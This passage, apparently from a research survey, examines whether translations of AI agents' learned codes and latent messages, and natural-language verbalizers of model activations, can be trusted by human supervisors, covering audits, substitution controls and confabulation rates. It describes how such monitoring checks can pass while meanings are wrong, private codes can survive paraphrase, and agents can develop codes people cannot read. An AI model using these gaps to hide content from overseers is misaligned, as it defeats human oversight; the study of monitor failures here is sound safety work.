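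Suppose a translation matches the message perfectly except in one odd context, where the divergence is 10 nats. That is a serious error. If the message makes the receiver certain of something in that context, the translation gives it a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The table shows what happens if the odd context is rare when the engineers compute the score and common later.

| | When scored | Later |
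|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in the odd context | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Score $D$ | 0.01 | 5 |
| Bound on the loss, $\sqrt{2D}$ | 0.14 | 3.16 |
| Largest loss actually possible | 0.001 | 0.5 |

The translation is the same in both columns. When scored, it looks safe, and the bound even overstates the risk, because a receiver that lost all its reward in the odd context would lose only 0.001 on average. Later, the bound is 3.16 on a reward that can't exceed 1, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is already useless when the odd context makes up 5 per cent of cases.

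The bound can fail even if the odd context doesn't become more common, because the proof has a gap. Step 1 averages over contexts using the score's weights, which depend partly on how often people use the phrase in each context. The reward averages over contexts as they actually occur. The proof treats these two averages as equal, which is true if the receiver's context is independent of the sender's state, but not in general. Suppose the agent sends $z$ equally often in two contexts, and people use the phrase 999 times as often in the first as in the second. If the translation is perfect in the first context and off by 10 nats in the second, $D$ is still 0.01 and the stated bound is still 0.14. But the receiver could lose the whole reward in the second context, which accounts for half the times it gets this message. Andreas and colleagues present the result as an idealised one meant to give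 intuition, which it does well, but it would not be a sound basis for certifying a robot.

A second proposition explains what belief matching adds to ordinary machine translation. Suppose different groups of people play the game by different strategies and use different phrases, and one group's strategy mirrors the agent's. The belief-matching translator will choose that group's phrases even if they are rare, whereas one that picks the most probable phrase may choose a common, uninformative one. This guarantee requires the right phrases to score exactly zero and all others to score above zero, but the second condition fails in the warehouse at night.

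### What the games measured

Andreas and colleagues tested their translator on two reference games as well as the driving game. In a reference game, both players see the same two colours or bird photographs, and the sender must tell the receiver which one is the target. Belief matching did best in both games, both from code to English and from English to code. In the colour game, a simulated human listener did slightly better with the agent's translated messages than with people's own descriptions, which suggests that the agent had found a better way to describe colours than the people had.

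In a reference game, the receiver's action is its guess about the sender's state, so testing behaviour also tests belief, at least about what distinguishes the two candidates. In the driving game, behaviour and belief are separate. The table repeats the driving-game figures given earlier and adds figures for the opposite direction of translation and for pairs of players who share a language. "Direct" is the cruder translator described earlier.

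| Translator | Games completed | Agent guesses the human's state | Simulated human guesses the agent's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Direct | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Belief-matching | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| None (shared language) | 0.71 for two agents, 0.77 for two people | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The translators can't be ranked by completion rate, because the rate hardly depends on the translation. Random translation did only 7 percentage points worse than two agents using their own code, and with 100 test games the standard error of each rate is nearly 5 points. The human's car repeated its recorded moves whatever the agent sent, so only one car could respond to a message, which limited what the agents could achieve. This test also covered only translation from English into the code, while a supervisor needs translation from the code into English.

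Guessing the state distinguished the translators in both directions, but the choice is between only two states, so a phrase that is wrong about a third state can still score full marks. If the choice were between a worker in the aisle and an empty aisle, "aisle 3 is blocked" and "a person is in aisle 3" would score equally well. The 100 test games were held out from the same set of recorded games that supplied the training data, so they test the translator on new games of a familiar kind.

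The simulated human listener is a regression model that scores how well a sentence fits a state, treating the sentence as an unordered bag of words. It therefore can't distinguish "After you stop, I go" from "After I stop, you go", which reverse who stops and who goes. In the driving game, its judgments differ from those of real people nearly a quarter of the time. It was also trained on the same data as the translator's model of human speech. If the crowd workers never encountered some situation, both models have to extrapolate what people would mean there, and they may make the same error. Real people might do better, since they know English from outside the game.

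### Translating without recorded human games

The belief-matching translator needs examples of people playing the agents' game. Levy and colleagues trained a translator without them. They collected the agents' messages and English image captions separately, with no information about which message went with which caption. They took a model that had already learned English, trained it further on the messages, and then had it translate back and forth between the two, adjusting it until the original text came back. But recovering the original text does not alone guarantee that the translation has the right meaning, because a translator could turn the code for zebras into "elephants" and then turn "elephants" back into the code for zebras.

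The agents played four versions of the photograph game, which differed in where the nine wrong photographs came from: the whole collection, nine categories other than the target's, the target's broad group (such as a cow when the target was a giraffe), or the target's own category (more giraffes).

Most of the measures compare the translation with the five human captions of the photograph and keep the best match. One of these, BLEU, scores shared word sequences from 0 to 100. Levy and colleagues also used CLIP, a neural network that rates how well a sentence fits a picture, and some counts of how varied the wording was.

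| Source of the text | BLEU | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Code from the game with other categories | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Code from the game with the same broad group | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Messages from untrained agents | 0.07 | 0.151 |
| Chinese captions | 5.65 | not given |
| Human captions in English | not applicable | 0.29 |

The other two games had BLEU scores between those in the first two rows. Messages from untrained agents score close to zero, so the translations do depend on something in the messages. But the translations fit the pictures much less well than real captions do.

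None of these measures tests what a message means in an unseen context. The test photographs were new, but only 0.84 to 6.85 per cent of the test messages, depending on the game, had not already appeared in training. The receiver's context is the other nine photographs, which none of the measures takes into account. The same captions serve as the standard in all four games, even though a message that distinguishes a giraffe from a fire hydrant can convey much less than one that distinguishes it from nine other giraffes.

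This matters most in the game with nine photographs from the same category. Levy and colleagues suspect that the agents there relied on features such as camera angle, background and object size. If so, a translation that matches the caption is probably wrong, because captions mostly describe objects and what they are doing. In one published example from this game, the message is one symbol followed by five copies of another, and the translation is "Two men are playing a video game together", which matches the caption word for word. Because the message has only two distinct symbols, much of that sentence probably came from the translator's knowledge of captions.

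A separate analysis supports this suspicion. Levy and colleagues took photographs that showed only one kind of object and, in the game with other categories, looked at which ones shared a message. Only 23 per cent of the messages had more than nine in ten of their photographs from a single broad group, such as animals. A translation that names a particular object will often be too specific for the other messages.

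The Chinese captions tested the method on a language that people can read. The system translated a caption about two zebras strolling across grassland as "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field," which is fluent and gets the grass right. Anyone who reads Chinese can see the mistake, but nobody can read the agents' codes to look for similar ones, and the scores for the codes are close to those for Chinese.

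### Later translators

Later work has produced dictionaries and decoders as well as full translations. Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, start from messages paired with lists of what each one was about. Their algorithm finds the pieces of code and meaning that are most informative about each other, records the pair, removes it from the data and repeats. In one learned code, it found that the symbols "7, 7" meant "not blue". *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) groups messages by the properties of what the agents observed, then looks for message positions that stay constant within each group.

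Nobody has a correct dictionary of a learned code to check against, so Boldt and Mortensen tested their algorithm on artificial and human languages. On English image captions, where the meanings were lists of the objects in each picture, most of the strongest entries were right. Lower-ranked entries translated "sink" as a toothbrush and "bride" as a dining table and a tie. These errors are examples of the warehouse problem. Brides appear in pictures with tables and ties, and "bride" was not on the list of object labels, so the algorithm chose from the labels it had. With a learned code, an entry like that might look sensible.

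Cope and McBurney (2025), in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, tried to recover meanings from behaviour alone. A speaker knows which square of a five-by-five grid is the goal and sends a message to a listener, who walks there. The decoder sees the messages and the moves, but not the goal or the listener's starting square. It guesses both, simulates a good player from that position, and learns to make the simulated player's moves match the real ones. The experimenters had assigned one message to each goal, so they could check the answers. The decoder identified 12 of the 25 goals. It placed 12 others one step from the correct square and the remaining goal two steps away.

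Those guesses are respectable, but the conditions were favourable because the simulated player used the same policy that had produced the real moves. The decoder also settled on a single answer for each goal, so its mistakes were consistent, and variation in its answers would not have revealed them. Cope and McBurney explain why behaviour is not enough to determine what messages mean, even when everyone plays perfectly. For example, "Go Up!" and "Go to tile 9!" can send the listener along the same route.

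Scores can also fail to reflect errors in translation between human languages. Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026), in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, had seven language-model players negotiate in a version of the board game Diplomacy. Some used English and the others used German, French or Arabic, with a machine translator between them. In 46 cases the translator turned "disarmament" into "armament". Across 75 games, the number of these reversals had almost no correlation with an automatic quality score (0.08) or with the players' average welfare (−0.04). It did correlate with failed orders (0.32) and with conflicts over territory (0.34). By contrast, needless introductions such as "here is the translation" sharply lowered the quality score but had almost no relation to failed orders. These correlations don't prove that the reversals caused the conflicts, but a quality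 score should fall when a translation reverses the meaning of a message.

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing unfamiliar cases. In its experiments, pairs of language models had to treat an imaginary alien. One model could see the symptoms, the other had the list of remedies, and every character they sent used up time. When the time limit was tight and the models could confer between rounds, the stronger ones developed codes that people could not understand. They could then reliably write and interpret new forms that fitted the code's grammar. The experiments tested the agents and not a translator, but they show that a learned code can have definite meanings for messages missing from the record, which a translator that had only memorised past messages could not translate.

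*Can LLMs Translate Human Instructions* (2025) tests translation in the other direction, from human instructions into the symbols a learning agent had developed for its surroundings. With the coarsest set of symbols, the language models translated perfectly in two navigation tasks. But one of the tasks requires the agent to push a block into place and use it as part of the route. Once the block had moved, the language models did not account for the change, and their translations failed.

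## Can agents succeed when a message's apparent content does little of the work?

A behavioural check on a translation assumes that the receiver's success depends on what the message conveys. Researchers have tested this assumption by interfering with the messages, and found that it holds in some systems but not in others.

### Signalling without listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling from positive listening in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and another agent shows positive listening if those messages change its behaviour. One might expect signalling to occur only alongside listening, since an agent gains nothing by informing a partner that ignores it.

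Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on games in which each agent chose from two, four or eight actions. Both agents could see a table of their rewards for every combination of actions, and the table changed at random every round. Before acting, each agent could send the other a single symbol. The agents seemed to be announcing their plans, because an agent's symbol carried information about its own next action. Lowe and colleagues measured this as speaker consistency, the mutual information between the symbol and the action, which is zero when the symbol gives no information about the action.

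| | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker consistency, normal training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Speaker consistency, scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Speaker consistency, separate networks for acting and signalling | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |
| Games in which changing the symbol had almost no effect on the other agent | 89.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |

The last row shows that the other agent hardly responded to the messages. In the scrambled runs, each agent received a random symbol instead of its partner's throughout training, so the messages could not have helped either agent. The symbols the agents sent were still about as informative as in the unscrambled runs. Lowe and colleagues traced this to the design of the network, which used the same internal features to produce both the action and the message. Those features had to separate the situations by the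 action they called for, so the symbols ended up tracking the actions by accident. When separate networks produced the actions and the messages, most of the effect disappeared. The receivers had little use for the symbols anyway, because the payoff tables alone predicted the partner's action about as well.

Translating one of these symbols as "I am about to take action 1" could be largely right about the sender, but the receiver's behaviour would be little evidence for the translation, as with the delivery robot that relied on its own camera.

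Receivers that ignore messages can also turn up among others that use them. In *Latent Telepathy* (2026), a study of robots that send each other compressed camera images, the experimenters replaced the messages with real ones from another environment, noise or zeros. Most of the trained policies fell to about chance at picking the right route. Two did not, because they had learned to look down a route and turn round if it was the wrong one. Their success did not depend on the message, although this strategy could be detected from their longer journeys.

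However, Lowe and colleagues warn that replacing messages with zeros can mislead, because neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar input and performance may drop even if the messages contained nothing useful. They recommend instead replacing one possible message with another and measuring the effect on the receiver.

### Success without the expected concepts

In a reference game, the receiver can't do well without using the sender's messages. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) says that success in such games trivially depends on having a code. But the code may be unrelated to the words a person would use for the pictures.

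Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt an earlier game. The sender and receiver saw the same two photographs, each showing a different concept from a set of 463, such as beavers and bayonets. The sender sent one of 100 symbols, and the receiver had to choose the target photograph. In a second version, the receiver saw different photographs of the same two concepts, so a sender looking at one beaver had to direct the receiver to another. In the original game, this change was meant to push the agents towards symbols that stand for concepts.

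Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how similar each pair of photographs was in the agents' internal representations, and correlated those similarities between sender and receiver. In the first version, when training succeeded, the correlation was 0.98, but the correlation with the original image features, which do capture what kind of object is in a picture, was only 0.33. The agents agreed with each other about which photographs were alike, but people would group them differently. For example, two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 for the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94. The mismatch was smaller in the second version, where the agents correlated at 0.90 with each other and at 0.40 (sender) and 0.37 (receiver) with the input.

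They then replaced the photographs with pairs of random noise vectors, which don't depict beavers or any other object. Agents from the first version chose the right vector 95 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Agents from the second version scored 87 per cent, better than their 83 per cent on the photographs of their own game. When the experimenters swapped which vector was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in over 99 per cent of pairs, so a symbol probably conveys a comparison, such as "the one with more of some feature", rather than a property of one picture.

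*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021), a follow-up, describes this as unsurprising. Agents can easily win by sending something like a fingerprint of each image, computed from low-level details, perhaps even individual pixels.

Suppose a translator renders one of these symbols as "the beaver". If one of two photographs shows a beaver, an English-speaking receiver given that phrase would pick the same picture as the agent given the symbol, so the translation passes a test of matching behaviour. The agents' success on noise shows that they can succeed without concepts, though they might still use them on photographs. Even so, that success and the low correlations together make "the beaver" a poor guess at what the symbol conveys.

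### An audit of latent messages

These agents were small networks with tiny vocabularies. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, applied the signalling/listening distinction to language models that pass each other their internal numbers. They studied a relay called LatentMAS, in which the sender reads a question and computes for a number of steps (40 in the reported experiments) without writing any words. The receiver then gets the sender's KV cache and generates the final answer. The receiver also has the question, so it can often work out the answer alone.

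Zhang and Emu replaced the message after the sender had produced it and before it entered the receiver, and left everything else as it was. Each question came with four settings:

- no message;
- the current-example message, which the sender produced for this question;
- an other-example message, which the same sender produced for a different question in the same test set, matched roughly for length;
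- a self-generated message, which the receiver produced for this question through the same interface and with the same amount of computation.

A message taken from another example looks normal to the receiver, unlike a message of all zeros. If it helps as much as the right message, the benefit doesn't come from anything the sender computed about the current question.

$P$ is the receiver's predicted distribution over the next token, $U$ is its average score on the task, and subscripts indicate the four settings. $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $X$ is a fact about the sender, mainly whether its own answer is correct. The audit uses five measures.

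| Measure | What it tests | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signalling | whether the message contains information about the sender | $I(z_{cur}; X)$ |
| Positive listening | whether having a message changes the receiver's predictions | $\mathbb{E}[JS(P_{cur}, P_{none})]$ |
| Causal influence | whether it matters which message the receiver gets | $\mathbb{E}[JS(P_{cur}, P_{other})]$ |
| Content-attributable gain | whether content about this question improves the score | $U_{cur} - U_{other}$ |
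| Self-substitution gap | whether a separate sender improves the score | $U_{cur} - U_{self}$ |

Adding and subtracting $U_{other}$ splits the overall effect of a message into two parts:

$$U_{cur} - U_{none} = (U_{other} - U_{none}) + (U_{cur} - U_{other})$$

The first part is the success the agents would have had with a message from another example, and the second is the gain attributable to the message's content. The split is arithmetic, so it requires no assumptions about how the receiver works.

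Zhang and Emu ran the audit with two Qwen3 models, which have about 4 and 8 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science). Effects below are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Test and model | Questions × runs | Overall effect | Effect of an other-example message | Content-attributable gain |
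|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | 100 × 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | 60 × 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, 4B | 60 × 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | 40 × 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 80 × 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 40 × 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

In the first row, the message has almost no overall effect on the 4B model on GSM8K because two larger effects nearly cancel. A message from another question lowered the receiver's score by about six points, and the right content raised it by about five. Zhang and Emu report that the 95 per cent intervals for both effects exclude zero. With the 8B model, both effects change sign, so content about the right question appears to do slight harm.

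MATH-500 is more worrying for anyone who wants to test translations. The message raised the 4B model's accuracy by 15 points, but a message from a different example produced more than half of that gain. For the 8B model, a message from a different example produced about four-fifths of the gain from the original message.

### How far to trust the numbers

With 40 problems and a single run, each problem is worth 2.5 points, so the 8B model's ten-point gain on MATH-500 comes from a net four problems. The interval for its content-attributable gain includes zero. For the 4B model, that interval runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points. Zhang and Emu averaged four other-example messages per problem, for 240 answers in total, so the lower bound of 0.42 points equals a single answer. The evidence that content helped the 4B model is about as weak as it can be while still excluding zero.

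The comparison with self-generated messages is also hard to interpret. For the 4B model on GSM8K, the self-substitution gap was −2.00 points, with an interval that crosses zero, so having a separate sender gave no clear benefit, even though the right content did better than the wrong content. For the 8B model on MATH-500, the gap was +10.00, with an interval from 2.50 to 20.00. Since the overall effect was also +10.00, the receiver's own message about the right problem added nothing over no message, while the sender's message about a wrong problem added eight points. This odd result suggests that chance played a part, or that the sender's messages have some useful feature unrelated to the problem.

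The measures based on predictions are also inconclusive. In some runs the first predicted token changed a lot but accuracy did not improve, and MATH-500 accuracy rose in some runs where the first token hardly changed. None of the published intervals for the content-attributable gain or the self-substitution gap fell entirely within one point of zero, so Zhang and Emu could not call any of these effects negligible. They also tested only one relay method, with two models from the same family.

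*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* audited the same relay on a larger scale, with 500 questions per run and five runs for each comparison. On GSM8K, the 4B model scored 1.52 points higher with the right message than with another question's message (90 per cent interval 1.08 to 1.96). The 8B model scored exactly 93.68 per cent with either message. The two audits used different questions, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but the larger one gives little reason to believe that correct content harms the 8B model. It supports the broader finding that it can matter very little which question a message came from. On a set of medical exam questions, zeroing the cache lowered the 8B model's score by 14.7 points, whereas giving it another question's cache lowered the score by 0.4.

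It is still unclear why a cache from another question helps at all. The receiver may benefit from the sender's instructions, which are the same in every cache. It may also benefit from having more material to attend to, whatever it is about. The larger audit replaced whole caches, so it didn't separate these possibilities.

### When the receiver needs the content

Latent messages can still carry information that the receiver needs. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* also tested the relay on a task that the receiver cannot do alone. The sender sees a list of four made-up names, each with a made-up signal word. The receiver sees only a question about which name goes with a given word. With the right cache, the 8B model answered all 1,500 questions correctly over three runs. With a cache from a list that did not contain the answer, it scored 23 to 25 per cent, about the same as guessing among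 four options. With a cache from another question, it scored about 11 per cent, because in roughly 64 per cent of cases it gave the answer that would have been right for that other question.

So the same relay that made no difference to the 8B model's arithmetic can transmit an entire list of arbitrary names. The relay mattered here because the receiver needed the content. But a message can fail to convey content even when the receiver needs it. Cache-to-Cache, a system that converts one model's cache for use by a different model, scored 23 per cent on this task with either the right or the wrong cache. It scored 6 per cent with zeros instead, so its messages clearly affected the receiver without conveying the facts it needed.

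*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) reports that message content had strong effects in a different type of model. A diffusion language model starts from a text full of blanks and repeatedly revises all of it, instead of writing from left to right. In this system, the sender compresses its half-finished state into four vectors of 128 numbers, which the receiver takes in while working on its own text. The researchers removed the message or replaced it with one from another example, leaving the receiver's question, context and text unchanged.

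| Task | No message | Right message | Another example's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of made-up facts, small model | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% |
| Looking up a code in the other agent's table, 7B model | 9.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Science questions, 7B model | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% |

They also made more precise substitutions. In the first task, they changed one of the sender's facts and kept the receiver's context fixed. The receiver changed its answer in 89.4 per cent of cases, and in 72.9 per cent it gave the answer that the new fact implied. In the code task, it did so every time. As they point out, this tests whether the vectors carry a relevant fact, and it doesn't require translating them.

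The 1,000 science questions, each with eight options, are closer to ordinary work. Each of the two agents held one of the two facts needed for an answer, along with some irrelevant ones. Gazzaev and colleagues report a content effect of 34.0 points (interval 30.7 to 37.2), but the right message improved on silence by only 8.2 points (5.7 to 10.7). The other 25.8 points come from the harm done by a wrong message. Replacing the right message with a wrong one measures the benefit and the harm together, so the content effect can be large even when the benefit is modest. The content-attributable gain in Zhang and Emu's audit has the same ambiguity.

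Training partly explains why Gazzaev and colleagues found such strong effects. The researchers trained the connection between the models for each task, using correct answers, rather than leaving the agents to invent a code. LatentMAS passes on whatever is in the sender's cache. The researchers' tasks also split the necessary information between the agents, which the arithmetic and medical questions do not.

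### What this means for testing a translation

In a LatentMAS relay, the 8B model answered 93.68 per cent of GSM8K questions correctly even when it received messages about entirely different questions. If engineers translated the messages into English and the model got the same score from the translations, that score alone would not show that they were faithful, because a translation that described the wrong question could in principle do just as well. The audits did not test this, since they replaced one cache with another rather than with sentences. A model that reads "the train leaves at noon" during a question about apples may ignore the sentence or get confused by it.

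The content-attributable gain roughly indicates how much a test of this kind can reveal. If replacing a message with an irrelevant one of the same kind doesn't lower the score, a translation can lose all the content about the question and still match the original's score. If the replacement lowers the score by 89 points, as in the task with made-up names, a translation that keeps the full score must preserve at least the name that answers the question. On MATH-500, by Zhang and Emu's estimate, losing the content about the question would lower the 4B model's score by at most about seven points out of fifteen, which is hard to detect with 60 problems.

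Engineers can apply the same control to the translations. After testing the receiver with the translation of the right message, they can test it with the translation of a message from another question. If the score stays the same, the first result gives almost no evidence about whether the translation is right. Engineers can learn more by changing the situation as well as the message.

Even a large drop shows only that some content matters, not which content. In the science task, Gazzaev and colleagues first trained the message encoder to preserve the answer label, so a message might convey the scientific fact that the sender read, or only that the sender favours option C. "Earthworms loosen soil" and "the answer is C" are very different translations, but both could lead the receiver to the right option. The replacement messages always came from questions with a different answer, so they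 would mislead the receiver under either reading. The more precise substitutions in the other tasks are better evidence, since a translation that leaves out the altered fact can't explain why the receiver's answer changed with it.

If a message's content adds little to the agents' success, that isn't evidence that a translation of it is false, either. A message can carry accurate information that the receiver doesn't need, as the symbols in Lowe and colleagues' games did, and a faithful translation would report that information. A supervisor might still want to know it, but behaviour can't confirm the translation in such a case.

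None of these audits tested a translator. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*. They trained a small network to answer set questions about a cache produced by a 4B Qwen3 model, then compared its answers with the sender's public statements. The comparison detected 93.1 per cent of substituted caches, with the false-alarm rate set at 5 per cent. The network chooses from prewritten answers, so it is easy to score but can't report anything missing from the list. As they note, reading information from a model's internal state does not establish that the model uses it. The network also works from a compressed copy of the cache, so it can't detect some changes to a message.

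## Do translations of hidden states that pass their own test say true things?

A verbalizer is a model that describes hidden states in words, and it could be used to translate latent messages. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models have built several verbalizers, and they usually call a hidden state an activation.

Most of these studies examine activations within a single model, so applying their findings to messages between agents is an inference. A typical verbalizer translates one vector from one layer rather than a whole KV cache, and agents that train together may exchange vectors unlike any that an ordinary model produces. Both differences probably make messages harder to translate than activations. Researchers studying activations at least know what text the model was given, and can check many of the verbalizer's claims against it.

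### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a verbalizer that comes with its own test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) pairs the verbalizer with a reconstructor, a model that rebuilds the activation from the verbalizer's words. The pair learns without examples of correct translations.

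1. Run the model under study (the target) on some text, and record the activation $h$ at one position, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. Give $h$ to the verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the target. The vector takes the place of one token in a fixed prompt that asks for a description, and the verbalizer writes a text $s$ of four or five short snippets.
3. Give $s$, and nothing else about the activation, to the reconstructor. This is another copy of the target, without its later layers, and it outputs a vector $\hat{h}$.
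4. Measure the distance between $h$ and $\hat{h}$. Adjust the reconstructor to bring its output closer to $h$, and reward the verbalizer for texts that lead to a small distance.

The researchers scale all activations to length one. Training then minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2\big]$$

and the usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2\big]}$$

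Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returns the average, whatever the text, scores 0, and one that recovers every activation exactly scores 1. The verbalizers for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The test resembles the back-translation that Levy and colleagues used for learned codes. In one respect it is stricter than the behavioural check. If $\hat{h}$ equalled $h$, a receiver given $\hat{h}$ would act as it does on $h$ in every context, including untested ones. But this guarantee applies only to a receiver of the rebuilt vector. A supervisor reads $s$, which only has to let the reconstructor rebuild $h$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable, "or even to bear any semantic relation" to what the activation contains.

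The readable English comes from a preliminary stage. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text that broke off at random points and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at each break. Training the verbalizer and reconstructor on these descriptions brought the reconstruction score to 0.3 or 0.4 before the main training began. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to its initial style. In early experiments without the preliminary stage, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the reconstruction score kept rising.

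A verbalizer's starting point also affects which readable description it produces. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner in which verbalizers with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well, although their explanations differed in plausibility. The explanations look like rival translations with about the same score.

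### Is the English a private code?

Even fluent text could be a code that only the reconstructor understands. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French each made reconstruction only slightly worse, and the effect did not grow during training. Summarising them in two or three sentences made it much worse, but a summary also leaves out information.

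Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on the verbalizer that Anthropic released for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Another model that had not been trained with the pair reworded the explanations. The median rewording moved the reconstruction by only 2.1 per cent of the distance to the reconstruction from another activation's explanation, while shuffling the words moved it by 15.2 per cent. About one rewording in twenty moved it by more than a quarter of that distance, and a reader cannot tell from the text which ones will.

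So the reconstructor apparently works with ordinary English, whoever wrote it. But paraphrasing can only reveal a code that depends on the wording. If the pair used "elephants" to mean zebras, which back-translation also allowed, a good paraphrase or French translation would still mention elephants, and the reconstruction would be just as good even though the text was false.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found codes of this kind in a small artificial setting. The inputs were stories and marketplace scenes with blanks for particular facts, so the correct description was always known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor came to depend on false wording, and changing that wording made the reconstruction worse. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had not been trained on this verbalizer's output. In the blanks that carried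 codes, the share of claims on which the reconstruction depended fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent. True claims still affected the reconstruction as before, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse at reading descriptions.

Changing the reader can therefore reveal a code that survives rewording. The small drops under paraphrase are good evidence that the released verbalizers use words normally, but almost no evidence that the sentences are true.

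### How many of the claims are true?

These translations often make false claims. In one case the target model had read a passage about Korean historical records, and the translation named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such fluent inventions confabulations. They had another Claude model extract the checkable claims from translations and compare them with the input. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, while the reconstruction score about doubled.

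Lek and colleagues used a language model to split each explanation into single claims and check whether the source text supported each one. For the four released verbalizers they examined, the source contradicted or did not support between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims. For example, one source text gives the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation has the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

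Lek and colleagues also trained new verbalizers for three open models by Anthropic's method, and found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. Reconstruction correlated strongly with their confabulation index (0.78, 0.96 and 0.90), but half of the index's weight is for writing defects such as repetition and self-contradiction. Unsupported content alone rose by at most 11 percentage points, which is not very far from Anthropic's flat rate. The two teams used different models and judges, and Lek and colleagues also count claims that the source merely fails to support. Explanations did not become more truthful as reconstruction scores improved in either study.

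These counts don't exactly measure mistranslation, because a claim can be right about the activation even when the source text doesn't support it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations indicated that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker before anything in the prompt suggested it. A judge comparing that claim with the prompt would presumably mark it as unsupported. But the researchers later found training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English and left the responses in the original language, which could well teach a model to infer a user's "real" language. The claim was therefore probably right about the activation.

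The three invented surnames are harder to excuse in this way, but even text like that can be useful. Given only an explanation, Lek and colleagues' judge correctly answered 79 to 86 per cent of classification questions about the source's topic, tense and other features. It also picked the true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. A reader who learns that somebody's real name comes next knows a good deal about the continuation, even if every name in the explanation is wrong.

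### Why one false claim hardly changes the score

The reconstruction test would discourage false claims if they misled the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. Deleting a false claim related to the text harmed it more than deleting an unrelated false one. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers conclude that the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

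Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, interpret the same result differently. They think the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject of the text, and that true claims do well because they are usually the closest. The deletion test can't distinguish the two interpretations because truth and closeness were correlated in it, as people and blocked aisles were in the warehouse.

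Denamganaï's experiment does separate them. One explanation correctly described a conversation as being about trademark compliance. A second version changed only the word "trademark" to "copyright". A paraphrase kept all the claims but changed several words. Denamganaï fed all the versions to the reconstructor and measured the angle between each reconstruction and the real activation. The table gives averages over conversations.

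| Change to the explanation | Effect on its claims | Increase in the reconstruction's error |
|---|---|---|
| One claim altered | one becomes false | 0.06 degrees |
| Light paraphrase | none | 1.78 degrees |
| Replaced with another activation's explanation | most become false | 23.86 degrees |

Rewording true claims damaged the reconstruction more than making one of them false. This is partly because the reconstruction was already about 22 degrees away from the activation, and changing one token moved it by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. The total error therefore barely grew, just as someone 22 kilometres north of home who walks 1.6 kilometres east ends up only about 60 metres further away.

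Denamganaï then used the reconstructor to choose between explanations. It selected an activation's own explanation over one written for a different activation in all 320 comparisons. It selected the original over a version with one false claim only 60.2 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval of 47.1 to 72.8, which is compatible with guessing. It may still favour true claims slightly, because swapping in random words produced results between 48 and 51 per cent.

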